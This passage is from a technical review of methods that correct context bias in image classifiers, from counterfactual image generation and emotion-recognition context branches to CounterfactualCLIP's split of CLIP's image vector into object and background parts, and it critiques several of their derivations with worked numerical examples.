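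A more ambitious approach generates the whole picture again. De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, train a generator that makes an image from a list of attributes and from noise, which stands for everything the attributes leave out. They change an attribute of an existing picture in three steps that go back to Pearl:

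1. Abduction: infer the noise that produces the actual picture from its actual attributes.
2. Action: change the attribute.
3. Prediction: run the generator with the new attribute and the same noise.

For each pixel, the generator predicts a mean and a spread. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.70, and the generator predicts a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.05 for a picture with a bird. The noise is (0.70 − 0.60) / 0.05 = 2. If the generator predicts a mean of 0.30 and the same spread without the bird, the same noise gives the new pixel a brightness of 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.40. The new pixel is still two spreads brighter than the predicted mean, so details of the original carry over.

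The generator also has layers of hidden variables between the attributes and the pixels. In the first version, these variables are part of the noise and stay fixed. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that several sets of hidden values may then explain the same picture equally well, so the counterfactual may not be unique. In the second version, the hidden variables depend on the attributes and act as mediators, so the researchers can estimate direct and indirect effects on the image itself.

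In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. They run the steps backwards to turn a picture into noise, change an attribute, then run the steps forwards. The noise mostly records low-level structure, so they add a second code for the picture's high-level content. Inferring that code again at each step preserves backgrounds better.

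Rasal and colleagues describe a trade-off between making the requested change and preserving everything else. Either failure would distort a context-only score. A weak edit leaves traces of the bird, while a strong one alters the lake, so the score is for a different scene. Researchers usually check an edit with a separate predictor of the new attribute. If that predictor relies on water, it may still predict a waterbird after the bird is gone.

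Generators of this kind also need training images with recorded attributes. Both teams intend theirs for medical images, which often have such records. Most photograph collections have labels for objects but few for anything else.

### Training a context branch

A second network can learn from masked pictures, so that masks are no longer unusual to it. *Robust Emotion Recognition in Context Debiasing* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from HII-DPO's) introduces CLEF, a method that uses such a branch in judging the emotions of people in photographs. Its main dataset, EMOTIC, has 23,571 photographs of 34,320 people, labelled with 26 emotions. In a sample of the training pictures, those with seaside scenes showed only positive emotions, so a model trained on such pictures can mistake an unhappy person on a beach for a happy one.

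CLEF keeps an existing emotion model, which receives the person and the surroundings. The new branch receives the same photograph with the person's box set to zero. It is a ResNet-152 that has already learned to recognise places from Places365, a collection of labelled scenes. If E is the existing model's score for an emotion and C is the branch's score, then

full score = log σ(C + E)

context-only score = log σ(C + e\*)

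corrected score = log σ(C + E) − log σ(C + e\*)

Here σ is the sigmoid function and e\* is a learned constant, the same for every picture, that replaces the missing E. The training loss penalises errors in both the full and the context-only predictions. It also includes a Kullback–Leibler divergence term, which limits how much the two sets of predictions differ.

Without the log-sigmoid, C would cancel and the corrected score would be E − e\*. With it, the context changes how much the existing model's evidence counts. The following values assume E = 2 and e\* = 0:

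| Branch's score C | Full score | Context-only score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2.13 | −4.02 | 1.89 |
| 0 | −0.13 | −0.69 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

CLEF gives evidence for an emotion a lot of weight when the surroundings point away from that emotion, and almost none when they already predict it. This could lower the score for happiness even when a person on a beach really is happy.

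The constant e\* controls the strength of the correction. Suppose C rises from 0 to 2. If e\* is 3, the context-only score rises by only 0.04, so the method subtracts hardly any of the context's contribution. If e\* is −3, it rises by 1.74. The reference state should therefore matter, and Yang and colleagues confirmed this with two existing models, CD-Net and EmotiCon:

| Reference state | CD-Net, EMOTIC | EmotiCon, EMOTIC | CD-Net, CAER-S | EmotiCon, CAER-S |
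|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.87 | 35.28 | 85.33 | 88.65 |
| Learned constant | 32.51 | 38.05 | 88.41 | 90.62 |
| Average features | 27.85 | 33.18 | 83.06 | 85.67 |
| Random features | 24.61 | 28.77 | 76.43 | 78.25 |

The EMOTIC figures are mean average precision (mAP). To calculate it, researchers rank all the pictures by their score for one emotion, measure how consistently the correct ones come first, and average over emotions. The CAER-S figures are accuracies on about 70,000 stills from television shows, with seven emotions. Average features make the results here worse than no correction, although they worked slightly better than zeros for Tang and colleagues, so a reference state that suits one network may fail in another.

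All five emotion models that Yang and colleagues tried did better with the learned constant, by 2.8 to 4.0 points on EMOTIC and 2.0 to 3.1 points on CAER-S. The EMOTIC gains were uneven across emotions. Average precision for "anticipation" rose by 29 to 37 points, which accounts for 29% to 44% of each model's average gain. "Excitement" and "doubt/confusion" got worse in all five models.

It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on isolating the context. When Yang and colleagues left the person visible to the branch, 60% to 76% of the improvement remained. Removing the branch gave results close to those of the original models. Yang and colleagues did not report a version that trains with the branch but skips the subtraction, which would separate the effect of the training from that of the correction.

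The branch alone reached 62.87% accuracy on CAER-S, even though its input excluded the person being classified. Television scenes may be that informative, or the branch may have recognised clips from its training data. The stills come from video clips, and Yang and colleagues divided them at random into training and test sets, so stills from one clip could have fallen into both.

A more basic limitation is that the branch measures how well a network trained for the purpose can predict the label from the surroundings, not how much the existing model uses them. If the existing model did not use the sea, the branch would still associate the sea with happiness, and the correction would penalise the model for a shortcut it does not use.

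### Learning a vector for the context

A context branch needs a box around the person or object, which many image datasets lack. In *Contextual Debiasing for Visual Recognition With Causal Mechanisms*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) try to represent the context without such a box. Their Causal Context Debiasing (CCD) module attaches to an existing multi-label classifier and treats context as a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes them appear related. The module intervenes to remove the confounder's effect, then uses a counterfactual comparison to obtain a total direct effect free of context bias.

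Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *In Pursuit of Causal Label Correlations for Multi-label Image Recognition*, explain that CCD forms its context vector by fusing features from early epochs, the first passes through the training data. This makes sense if a network learns scenes before objects, but early features are likely to describe both. Chen and colleagues also tested early features as the context vectors in their own method. The early features proved useful even though they don't isolate the context: on objects without their usual companions, mAP was 27.8, compared with 22.1 for random vectors.

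CCD has had modest results in other teams' comparisons. Chen and colleagues supplied all but the last row of this table. In *Explicit Modeling of Causal Factors and Confounders for Image Classification*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) reran CCD on photographs of 172 kinds of dish.

| Test | Baseline | CCD |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff, usual companions absent (mAP) | 21.9 | 23.8 |
| COCO-Stuff, usual companions present (mAP) | 65.5 | 65.3 |
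| Trained on MS-COCO, tested on NUS-WIDE (mAP) | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Trained on NUS-WIDE, tested on MS-COCO (mAP) | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Trained and tested on MS-COCO (mAP) | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| VireoFood-172 (accuracy) | 88.51 | 88.92 |

COCO-Stuff adds labels for materials and surroundings to MS-COCO, and NUS-WIDE is another large collection of labelled photographs. In the first two rows, CCD gains 1.9 points where context misleads and loses almost nothing where it helps, as intended. But feature-split, an older method that makes an object's features less dependent on what usually appears with it, reached 28.8 and 66.0 on the same tests. The large difference on MS-COCO is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues trained that baseline themselves, and its training may have differed from CCD's in other ways.

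### Looking for the object in patches

Xie and colleagues found that a network shared between categories reports more of the objects that are present, but also more that are absent. To correct these false reports without knowing where the object is, they cut each picture into four quarters, enlarge each quarter to full size and run the classifier on each. If a car is in the picture, at least one quarter should show it with less of the surroundings.

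Let p_k be the score of class k for the whole picture and q_jk its score for patch j. The method gives each patch a weight and adds up the weighted scores:

w_jk = exp(q_jk / τ) / Σ_l exp(q_lk / τ)

q_k = Σ_j w_jk q_jk

corrected score = p_k + λ q_k

A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring patch, while a large one brings the result close to a plain average. The weights are separate for each class, so "car" and "parking meter" can rely on different quarters. In this invented example τ and λ are both 1, and a parking meter raises the whole picture's score for "car" to 1 in both rows:

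| Picture | Patch scores for "car" | Combined patch score | Corrected score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking meter and car | 3, −1, −2, −2 | 2.86 | 3.86 | 0.98 |
| Parking meter only | −1, −2, −2, −2 | −1.52 | −0.52 | 0.37 |

Adding the patch score turns a false detection into a correct rejection. In the earlier comparison of subtraction with addition, an empty picture scored zero, so addition could not lower the score of an absent object. Real patch scores can be negative, so addition is more useful than it appeared in that example.

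The method can still fail because the formula favours a high-scoring patch whatever the reason for its score. If the quarter with the parking meter gets a high score for "car", the method will rely on that quarter. A quarter that shows the car usually shows some road as well. Large objects may also span several quarters, so that no patch shows the whole object.

The inference version applies an existing classifier to the patches without retraining it. Xie and colleagues report that its predictions on patches are often uncertain because it was trained only on whole pictures. The training version uses both whole pictures and patches, which share most of the network but have separate final layers. Another final layer computes the patch weights. Using different layers for the weights and the scores prevents an error in one from automatically reinforcing the other.

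On MS-COCO, a convolutional network called TResNetL gave these results:

| Version | mAP |
|---|---|
| Whole pictures (baseline) | 86.6 |
| Patches alone | 87.1 |
| Both, without retraining | 87.6 |
| Both, with retraining | 88.7 |

Retraining added 1.1 points, which is consistent with unfamiliar inputs having held the method back, but the training version's extra layers and more varied training examples could also explain the gain. Xie and colleagues had to enlarge the patches, because performance fell sharply when they trained on whole pictures and smaller patches together.

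Xie and colleagues argue that the gain comes from separating objects from the things they usually appear with, since enlarged patches alone do little better than whole pictures. But combining any two predictions with different errors often improves accuracy. In their tests, the combined prediction beat the better of the two individual predictions in almost every category, as one would expect from ordinary averaging. A useful control would combine predictions from the whole picture and from another view that keeps all the context, such as its mirror image.

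For pairs of objects that often occur together, the retrained version made fewer false detections than the baseline in about 76% of cases and more correct detections in about 77%. A classifier that had simply become more cautious would make fewer detections of both kinds.

The inference version looks more like a trade-off. Xie and colleagues tested it with a ResNet-101 on VG-256, which has 256 categories from Visual Genome. Averaged over categories, precision (the percentage of reported objects that are present) rose from 51.1 to 53.9, while recall (the percentage of present objects that are reported) fell from 48.2 to 46.3. When they counted all objects together, which gives common categories more influence, recall rose slightly, from 64.0 to 64.8, so recall probably fell mainly in rare categories. With retraining, both category averages were above the baseline, with precision at 52.0 and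 recall at 51.7.

The MS-COCO results don't show whether the inference version lowers recall, because Xie and colleagues report two different baselines for the same network. One has a precision of 87.2 and a recall of 76.4, and the other has a precision of 80.0 and a recall of 80.6. The inference version, with a precision of 87.9 and a recall of 76.5, is nearly the same as the first baseline. Compared with the second, its precision is about eight points higher and its recall about four points lower.

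### Whether object evidence can replace the context-only score

Xie and colleagues add the object-only score instead of subtracting the context-only score, and justify this by calling the object-only score a "complementary form" of the context-only score. Suppose a classifier gives "car" a probability of 0.9 for a car on a blank background and 0.6 for an empty road. These probabilities are not complements, because the complement of 0.6 is 0.4, not 0.9. They come from different pictures, and either can change while the other stays the same.

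The appendix to their paper offers a derivation based on the law of total probability. In simpler notation, it says

a × P(full) = b × P(object only) + c × P(context only)

where a, b and c are the probabilities of the three situations. This would be valid if the full picture were a category made up of the other two, so that a = b + c. P(full) would then be a weighted average of 0.9 and 0.6 and could not exceed 0.9. But a picture with both a car and a road is a third picture, and its score can be higher than either. If the classifier adds the scores behind the two probabilities, 2.20 and 0.41, it gets 2.60, which is a probability of 0.93.

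The derivation also gives a different formula from the one they use. They define α = a/c and β = b/c, and obtain λ = β / (1 − α). Since a = b + c, α equals 1 + β, so λ is −1, but their experiments use +1. They also divide the result by 1 − α and say that this makes no difference, but 1 − α is negative here, so the division would reverse the ranking.

The sum also leaves out the context-only score. With a full probability of 0.93 and an object-only probability of 0.9, the sum is 1.83 regardless of the score for the empty road. Subtracting the context-only score from the full probability gives 0.33 if the empty road scores 0.6 and 0.83 if it scores 0.1. The patch method may still improve a classifier by checking for local evidence of an object, but it does not estimate the total direct effect.

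### Removing context during training

Other methods reduce the network's dependence on context during training, so they do not need a context-only score for each new picture. They treat context as a confounder and train the network to make predictions that hold across many contexts.

*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* introduces CaaM, a module that splits each feature between an object part and a context part. The object part gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the context part gets the remainder. The method alternates between two steps. It regroups the training images to make the context part's predictions as inconsistent between groups as possible, then trains the object part to predict well in every group.

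The groups need not match human labels for context, which can be an advantage. In one grouping of the NICO photographs, all the birds in the sky had their wings spread, so training a network to ignore the difference between sky and ground could make it ignore wings too. On unfamiliar NICO contexts, CaaM was 46.6% accurate with its own groups and 45.8% accurate with groups based on human labels, compared with 42.5% for ordinary attention. It still had trouble with pictures of several objects, such as two bears or a horse with people, so it may reduce errors from accompanying objects less than errors from backgrounds.

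*Causality Compensated Attention for Contextual Biased Visual Recognition* (2023) uses two attention layers and repeated sampling to reduce the influence of context. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the method raised mAP on COCO-Stuff from 21.9 to 25.2 for objects shown without the things they usually appear with, but lowered it from 65.5 to 64.9 for objects shown with them.

Chen and colleagues try to keep those relations between objects that remain useful across contexts. They group the features of all the training pictures into 80 clusters, which stand for objects, scenes and textures. Their network combines the features for each label with each cluster in turn and averages the scores. It then averages the result with a prediction based on the label features alone. After this adjustment, seeing a person raises the probability of clothes and skis but slightly lowers that of a cat,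 although people and cats often appear together.

Their method scored 29.7 on objects without their usual companions and 69.6 on objects with them. Replacing the clusters with random vectors lowered these scores to 22.1 and 66.3, so most of the gain depends on what the clusters contain. This control makes their evidence stronger than a comparison with the baseline alone would. However, they acknowledge that they cannot tell exactly what each cluster means. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) object in *Prototype-based Causal Intervention for Multi-Label Image Classification* that a fixed set of clusters cannot adapt as the network's features change during training. They propose a more flexible alternative that needs only image-level labels.

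Emotion recognition offers a direct comparison between the two approaches. Much of the CLEF team also developed CCIM, a training-time method described in *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). On EMOTIC, CCIM raised EMOT-Net's mAP from 27.93 to 30.88, and CLEF raised it to 31.67. On CAER-S, accuracy rose from 74.51% to 75.82% with CCIM and to 77.03% with CLEF. Training alone therefore achieved about four-fifths of CLEF's gain on EMOTIC and about half on CAER-S.

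Wu and colleagues train against confounders and also subtract them. They use a detector to extract regions from food photographs and group similar regions into clusters. They treat a cluster dominated by one dish as evidence for that dish and a cluster shared by many dishes as a confounder. For each picture, the network combines the shared clusters into a single vector and subtracts it from the features of the whole picture. Accuracy on VireoFood-172 rose from 88.51% to 92.45%, but adding the region features brought it to 90.45% before any causal correction.

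The food photographs also show why features shared between classes are a poor definition of context. Tofu is part of the dish itself in both mapo tofu and braised tofu, but because the two classes share it, the method gave it less weight and relied too heavily on the sauce, which led to a new error.

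## Separating object evidence from background evidence inside CLIP

CounterfactualCLIP estimates the context-only score from values CLIP already computes while encoding the image, so it needs no mask or trained context branch. Peng and colleagues split the image vector into one contribution per patch, label each patch as object or background based on its contribution, and average the two groups separately. The resulting object and background vectors are in the space that images and texts share, so CLIP can score either one against a class description as it would a whole image.

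### The image vector as a sum

A vision transformer's layers add to the class token without overwriting it. After the last layer, the class token is its starting value plus everything the attention heads and feed-forward networks have added. The final map P is linear, so it applies to each part separately:

v = P t_cls + Σ_l P a_l + Σ_l P m_l

Here v is the image vector, t_cls is the class token's starting value, and a_l and m_l are what attention and the feed-forward network add to the token in layer l.

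Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this sum to study CLIP and divided the attention part further. Each attention head adds a weighted sum over tokens, so

P a_l = Σ_h Σ_j u_j^(l,h), where u_j^(l,h) = α_j^(l,h) P W^(l,h) t_j^(l−1)

The weight α is the attention that head h in layer l gives to token j, t_j is the token's content as it enters the layer, and W is the head's learned matrix. ViT-B/32 has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 50 tokens (49 patches and the class token), so the attention part of its image vector is a sum of 7,200 terms. Adding up the terms for a single head or patch gives its contribution to that sum.

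Peng and colleagues use the second grouping. Their token contribution is

v_j = Σ_l Σ_h u_j^(l,h) + ε/N

where N is the number of patches and ε stands for the class token and the feed-forward outputs. They replace these by their averages over a batch of pictures and share the result equally among the patches.

CLIP also normalises the class token before the final map, multiplying it by one factor and adding a shift. The method spreads this shift evenly over all the terms. Part of the shift depends on the mean and spread of the class token, which Gandelsman and colleagues recompute for each picture, although Peng and colleagues describe the shift as the same for every picture. The terms still add up to the image vector, but every patch receives an equal share of a shift that did not come from it, which can affect how closely the patch seems to match a class.

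*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) shows that the same approach works for versions of CLIP built on convolutional networks, which end in a single attention layer. The approach does not carry over directly to transformers that restrict attention to windows or grids of patches, according to *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024).

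### Testing whether attention is enough

The token contributions treat the class token and the feed-forward networks as constants. To justify this, Peng and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output by its average over many pictures and measures how much accuracy falls. They classified ImageNet pictures with these results (accuracy in %):

| Part ablated | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
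|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.63 | 68.58 | 74.01 | 76.40 |
| Class token | 64.96 | 68.16 | 73.72 | 75.88 |
| Feed-forward networks | 64.52 | 67.73 | 73.22 | 75.36 |
| Class token and feed-forward networks | 64.27 | 67.09 | 73.15 | 75.28 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Without the attention terms, CLIP classifies ImageNet images no better than chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes. Keeping only the attention terms lowers its accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Gandelsman and colleagues had found much the same, although their ViT-B/16 lost 3.2 points when they ablated the feed-forward outputs. They also found that nearly all of the attention terms' effect comes from the last four layers.

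The class-token row is puzzling because the class token starts as a learned vector that is the same for every picture, so replacing it with its average should change almost nothing. Gandelsman and colleagues instead ablated what the class token contributes when it attends to itself, and lost about one point. Peng and colleagues may have done the same. The difference matters a little because this self-attention term belongs to no patch, and the formula for v_j does not specify where it goes.

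The ablation supports leaving the feed-forward outputs out of the final sum, but it does not show that the feed-forward networks are unimportant. These networks also change the patch tokens that later attention layers read, and the ablation leaves those changes in place. Peng and colleagues' claim that the networks mainly normalise and rescale features therefore goes beyond their evidence.

Accuracy is also a lenient test for this purpose, because it depends only on which class scores highest, while a subtraction uses the scores themselves. If the ablation raised the "waterbird" score by half a point in every picture, most predictions might stay the same, but the estimated context-only score would be half a point too high.

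### Two meanings of "direct effect"

Both teams call u the "direct effect" of a head or token. The cause here is a part of the network, and "direct" means that its output goes into the final vector without passing through later layers. The direct effect of an object is instead the change in a class score when the object is added and the context stays fixed.

The bird's effect on the score can differ a great deal from the sum of its patches' contributions. In the earlier example of a landbird over water, the "landbird" score was 6 with the bird and 1 without it, so the bird's effect was 5. Suppose that the bird's own patches supply only 3 of those points, and the other 2 come from water patches because earlier layers copied information about the bird into them. Those 2 points are an indirect effect of the bird patches within the network, but they are part of the bird's direct effect in the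 picture, because the water is there with or without the bird. Adding up the contributions of the bird's tokens would give 3 and count the other 2 points as background.

### From token contributions to two vectors

CounterfactualCLIP next scores each token contribution against each class description, as if the patch were a whole picture, and converts the score to a probability with the sigmoid function σ:

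p_jc = σ(S(v_j, c))

The probability that patch j shows background is whatever remains after the best-matching class:

w_j = 1 − max_c p_jc

The background vector b and the object vector o_c for class c are weighted averages:

b = Σ_j w_j v_j / Σ_j w_j

o_c = Σ_j p_jc v_j / Σ_j p_jc

The method then rescales the object and background vectors to length one. Each picture has one background vector and a separate object vector for each candidate class.

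The more common softmax function would make a patch's class probabilities add up to one, leaving no probability for the background unless the user writes a description of it. The sigmoid treats each class separately, so a patch can have a low probability for every class.

A picture with three patches shows how this works. The patches show a landbird, its feet at the waterline, and open water. The cosines below are invented, all token contributions have length one, and the score is ten times the cosine:

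| Patch | Cosine with "landbird" | Cosine with "waterbird" | Weight for "landbird" | Weight for background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Feet | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Water | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

The bird's best match is "landbird", with a score of 3 and a probability of 0.95, so its background weight is 0.05. The water matches neither class and gets the largest background weight. Averaging the cosines with these weights gives the match between each vector and the two descriptions, before the rescaling to length one:

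| Vector | "Landbird" | "Waterbird" | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture (equal weights) | 0.04 | 0.07 | Waterbird |
| Object vector for "landbird" | 0.17 | 0.13 | Landbird |
| Background vector | −0.10 | 0.00 | Waterbird |

The whole image scores highest for the wrong class, while the object vector scores highest for the right one. The background vector's scores show that the error comes from the background, so subtracting them can correct it.

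Averaging discards information about how much of the picture is background. After rescaling, a strip of water in one corner and a lake that fills the frame both give a vector of length one, so b is a poor measure of what the strip contributed to the actual score. It is a more reasonable estimate of CLIP's output with the bird removed, since the attention weights in each head add up to one and the bird's share would go to the remaining patches. But those weights would not necessarily rise in proportion, and the contents of the patches would change too.

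### The weights depend on an unstated scale

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so its sigmoid lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If S is a plain cosine, even a perfect match gives a patch only a 73% probability of showing the object. CLIP normally divides the cosine by a constant τ, and in the released models this multiplies it by around 100. Peng and colleagues leave out the division in the main text, to simplify the derivation, and include it in an appendix. The same three patches get very different background weights depending on the multiplier:

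| Multiplier (1/τ) | Bird | Feet | Water | Weights above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.51 | All three |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.62 | Feet and water |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | Water |

The last column matters because Peng and colleagues describe two versions of the weighting. Their formulas use the probabilities as weights, but their step-by-step algorithm gives a patch a weight of one if its probability exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. They report that a threshold of around 0.3 works well.

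With plain cosines, a patch passes this threshold as background unless its best cosine exceeds 0.85, and the cosine between a picture and a matching caption in CLIP is typically only about 0.3. The patch also passes as object for every class unless the cosine is below −0.85. All patches would then count as both, so the object and background vectors would be almost identical to the image vector. Subtracting the background's scores at full strength would leave scores near zero for every class. Using the probabilities as weights would hardly help, because weights of 0.43, 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly equal.

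With a multiplier of 100, the threshold separates the patches in the example, but a patch counts as background only if its best cosine is below 0.0085. A small upward shift in all the cosines could leave no background patches, and the formula would then divide by zero. Such a shift is likely, and Gandelsman and colleagues remove it from their own patch scores by subtracting an average over all ImageNet class descriptions before applying a threshold. The published description of CounterfactualCLIP does not include this step.

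The number of classes also affects the result. A patch of plain sky counts as background in Waterbirds if it matches neither of two bird descriptions, but in ImageNet it would have to match none of 1,000. The background weight uses the highest probability, so adding descriptions can only lower the weight.

Since CounterfactualCLIP improves accuracy, its code presumably uses a scale or normalisation that makes the weights differ between patches. The paper alone isn't enough to determine which. Anyone reimplementing the method would need to check how much the weights vary before relying on a threshold of 0.3.

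### Scenery that resembles a class

The method treats whatever doesn't resemble a class as background, but context is harmful precisely when it does resemble one. If training has pulled a patch of sea strongly towards the text vector for "albatross", the method will give that patch a low background weight, and the patch will drop out of the estimate.

Suppose the water patch in the example had a cosine of 0.25 with "waterbird" instead of −0.05. Its cosine with "waterbird" would then exceed its cosine with "landbird" by 0.45, three times the original gap. But its background weight would fall from 0.62 to 0.08, and the background vector's margin for "waterbird" over "landbird" would fall slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09 before rescaling. The method would therefore subtract slightly less of the context, even though the context had become much more misleading.

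The NICO photographs contain a real case of this. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) examined contexts where CLIP did badly, such as cars in water. The evidence lay on the car when CLIP recognised it, but on the water and sky when CLIP answered "ship". CounterfactualCLIP may therefore treat the water and sky patches as parts of a ship if "ship" is on the list of classes.

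The problem is less severe when context gives each patch only weak support for a class, but that support adds up over many patches. Each patch then keeps a substantial background weight, and the average across patches still favours the wrong class. How often this happens has to be tested empirically, but the gains Peng and colleagues report suggest that the background vector captures at least some of the harmful context.

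### Information that moves between patches

Each token contribution corresponds to one patch's position, but its content may come from elsewhere in the image. Most direct contributions come from the last four attention layers, by which point the patches of a twelve-layer model have already exchanged information in eight layers.

Gandelsman and colleagues provide evidence that the contributions still follow the picture fairly well. They took 4,276 ImageNet pictures with known object outlines, scored each patch against the name of the object, and marked the high-scoring patches as object. They compared the results with those of other methods that produce a map of important regions:

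| Method | Pixels labelled correctly (%) | Overlap with true regions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Token contributions | 75.21 | 54.50 |
| GradCAM | 70.27 | 44.50 |
| Chefer et al. (2021) | 69.21 | 47.47 |
| Raw attention weights | 65.67 | 43.83 |

Overlap here is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over object and background. Token contributions did best on both measures but still mislabeled a quarter of the pixels. The test was also easier than CounterfactualCLIP's task, because the correct class name was given and the average over other class descriptions had been subtracted.

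A good outline doesn't prove that each patch holds only local information, either. The water patches could hold some information about the bird and still score lower for "landbird" than the bird's own patches. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives a reason to expect such mixing. It reports that CLIP's patches often direct attention away from the relevant region, and that redirecting it improves region labelling on eight benchmarks.

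Mixing can leave object evidence in the background vector, and it can also leave context in the object vector if the bird's patches contain information about the water.

Agarwal and colleagues group similar patches into clusters, mask each cluster in turn, and measure how the prediction changes, rather than relying on contributions alone. Masking a region before the network runs also removes its influence on other patches, so this measures the region's whole effect. The drawbacks are one extra run per cluster and the unnatural inputs that masks create. The method would be a useful check on CounterfactualCLIP. If masking the water changes the "waterbird" score much more than the water's token contributions predict, much of the water's influence must travel through other patches.

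### The split into object, context, interaction and residual

Peng and colleagues also give a theoretical account of what the two vectors represent. It divides the vector of a picture with object x and context z into four parts:

v = e(x) + e(z) + r(x, z) + η

Taking the inner product of each part with a class description divides the class score in the same way. After shifting all vectors so that their overall average is zero, the parts are as follows:

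- The object part e(x) is the average vector of all training pictures that show x.
- The context part e(z) is the average vector of all training pictures that show z.
- The interaction r(x, z) is g(x, z) − e(x) − e(z), where g(x, z) is the average vector of the pictures that show both.
- The residual η is the difference between the individual picture and g(x, z), such as the effect of the bird's pose.

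The four parts always add up to v because of how r and η are defined. Peng and colleagues also claim that the parts are uncorrelated across the training data, which would mean that each measures something separate. They further claim that no other split has this property.

Their proof has to show that the interaction averages to zero over all the pictures of a given object. It reaches this result as follows:

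E[r | x] = E[g | x] − e(x) − E[e(z)] = e(x) − e(x) − 0 = 0

The last term should be E[e(z) | x], the average context part among pictures of x. The proof instead uses the average over all pictures, which is zero by construction. The two are equal if objects and scenes occur independently, but albatrosses, for example, appear mostly at sea. The proof therefore ignores the correlation between objects and scenes that the method is meant to correct.

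The following invented example shows the consequences. Suppose that half the training pictures show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and that 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. The classifier is purely additive: a waterbird adds 1 to the "waterbird" score and a landbird subtracts 1, while water adds 1 and land subtracts 1. There is no interaction, but the definitions above produce one:

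| Picture | Average score | Object part | Context part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | −1.8 |
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | −1.9 | −1.9 | 1.8 |

Because 95% of waterbird pictures also show water, their average score is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.9. The object part therefore includes most of the effect of the usual background, and the context part includes most of the effect of the usual bird. Adding the two parts counts both effects almost twice in familiar pairings, and the supposed interaction only cancels this double counting.

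*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011), which Peng and colleagues cite, gives a version of the split that allows the object and context parts to correlate with each other. It requires only that an interaction be uncorrelated with the parts it is built from. In the example, this version correctly assigns 1 to the waterbird, 1 to the water and 0 to the interaction.

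For this version, Chastaing and colleagues assume that no combination of values is too rare compared with what independence would predict. For objects and scenes, the ratio inside the pointwise mutual information must therefore stay above some positive number for every pairing. If the training data contained no albatross in a forest, their result would no longer guarantee a unique split. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves a similar result under different assumptions, one of which rules out cases where one input completely determines another.

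The parts are also harder to compute when inputs are correlated. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes that simple formulas exist only for independent inputs. With just two inputs, such as object and scene, Chastaing and colleagues can find the parts by solving a system of linear equations. However, someone would first have to label the scene in each training picture.

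### Independence does not remove interaction

Peng and colleagues are also wrong that the interaction disappears if every object appears equally often with every scene. The interaction is a property of the classifier, so balancing the data does not necessarily remove it. Let the object x and the context z each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let the score be their product, x × z. The average score is zero for either value of x and for either value of z, so the object and context parts are both zero. The whole score is therefore interaction, even though the data are balanced.

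A classifier that gives a high score only when the object suits the scene would behave this way. A balanced dataset may discourage CLIP from learning such a rule, as Peng and colleagues argue elsewhere based on the training gradient. But the interaction can be nonzero even when the training data are balanced.

This interaction also differs from the one in mediation analysis, which compares the presence of an object or context with its absence. In the earlier table of four scores (0, 1.5, 2 and 4), the mediation interaction was 0.5. If the four cases are equally common, the split into averages gives the picture with both object and context an interaction of only 0.125. The rest of the 0.5 goes into the overall average and the object and context parts.

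CounterfactualCLIP doesn't compute any of these averages over the training data, so the errors in the proof don't make its calculations wrong, but they do weaken the explanation of why it works. Peng and colleagues call the score from e(z) the pure context score, but e(z) for the sea is an average over pictures that often contain seabirds. In the example, water has a context part of 1.9 when its true effect is 1. The background vector comes from patches of a single picture. It could estimate the context-only score better or worse than e(z) does, and the theory gives no reason to expect the two to agree.

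### What the minimum-error proof shows

Peng and colleagues call the background vector the optimal first-order estimate. They support this with the well-known theorem that the mean of a random quantity, given the information available, is the prediction with the smallest average squared error. For example, if all you know about a day is that it is in July, the best guess for its temperature by this measure is the July average.

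Applied to the patches of one picture, the theorem shows that b, before the rescaling to length one, is the single vector a that minimises

Σ_j w_j ‖v_j − a‖²

This is true of any weighted average, so the theorem does not show that the weights are right. If the method gave every water patch a weight of zero and every bird patch a weight of one, the "background" vector would still be optimal in this sense, even though it would describe a bird.

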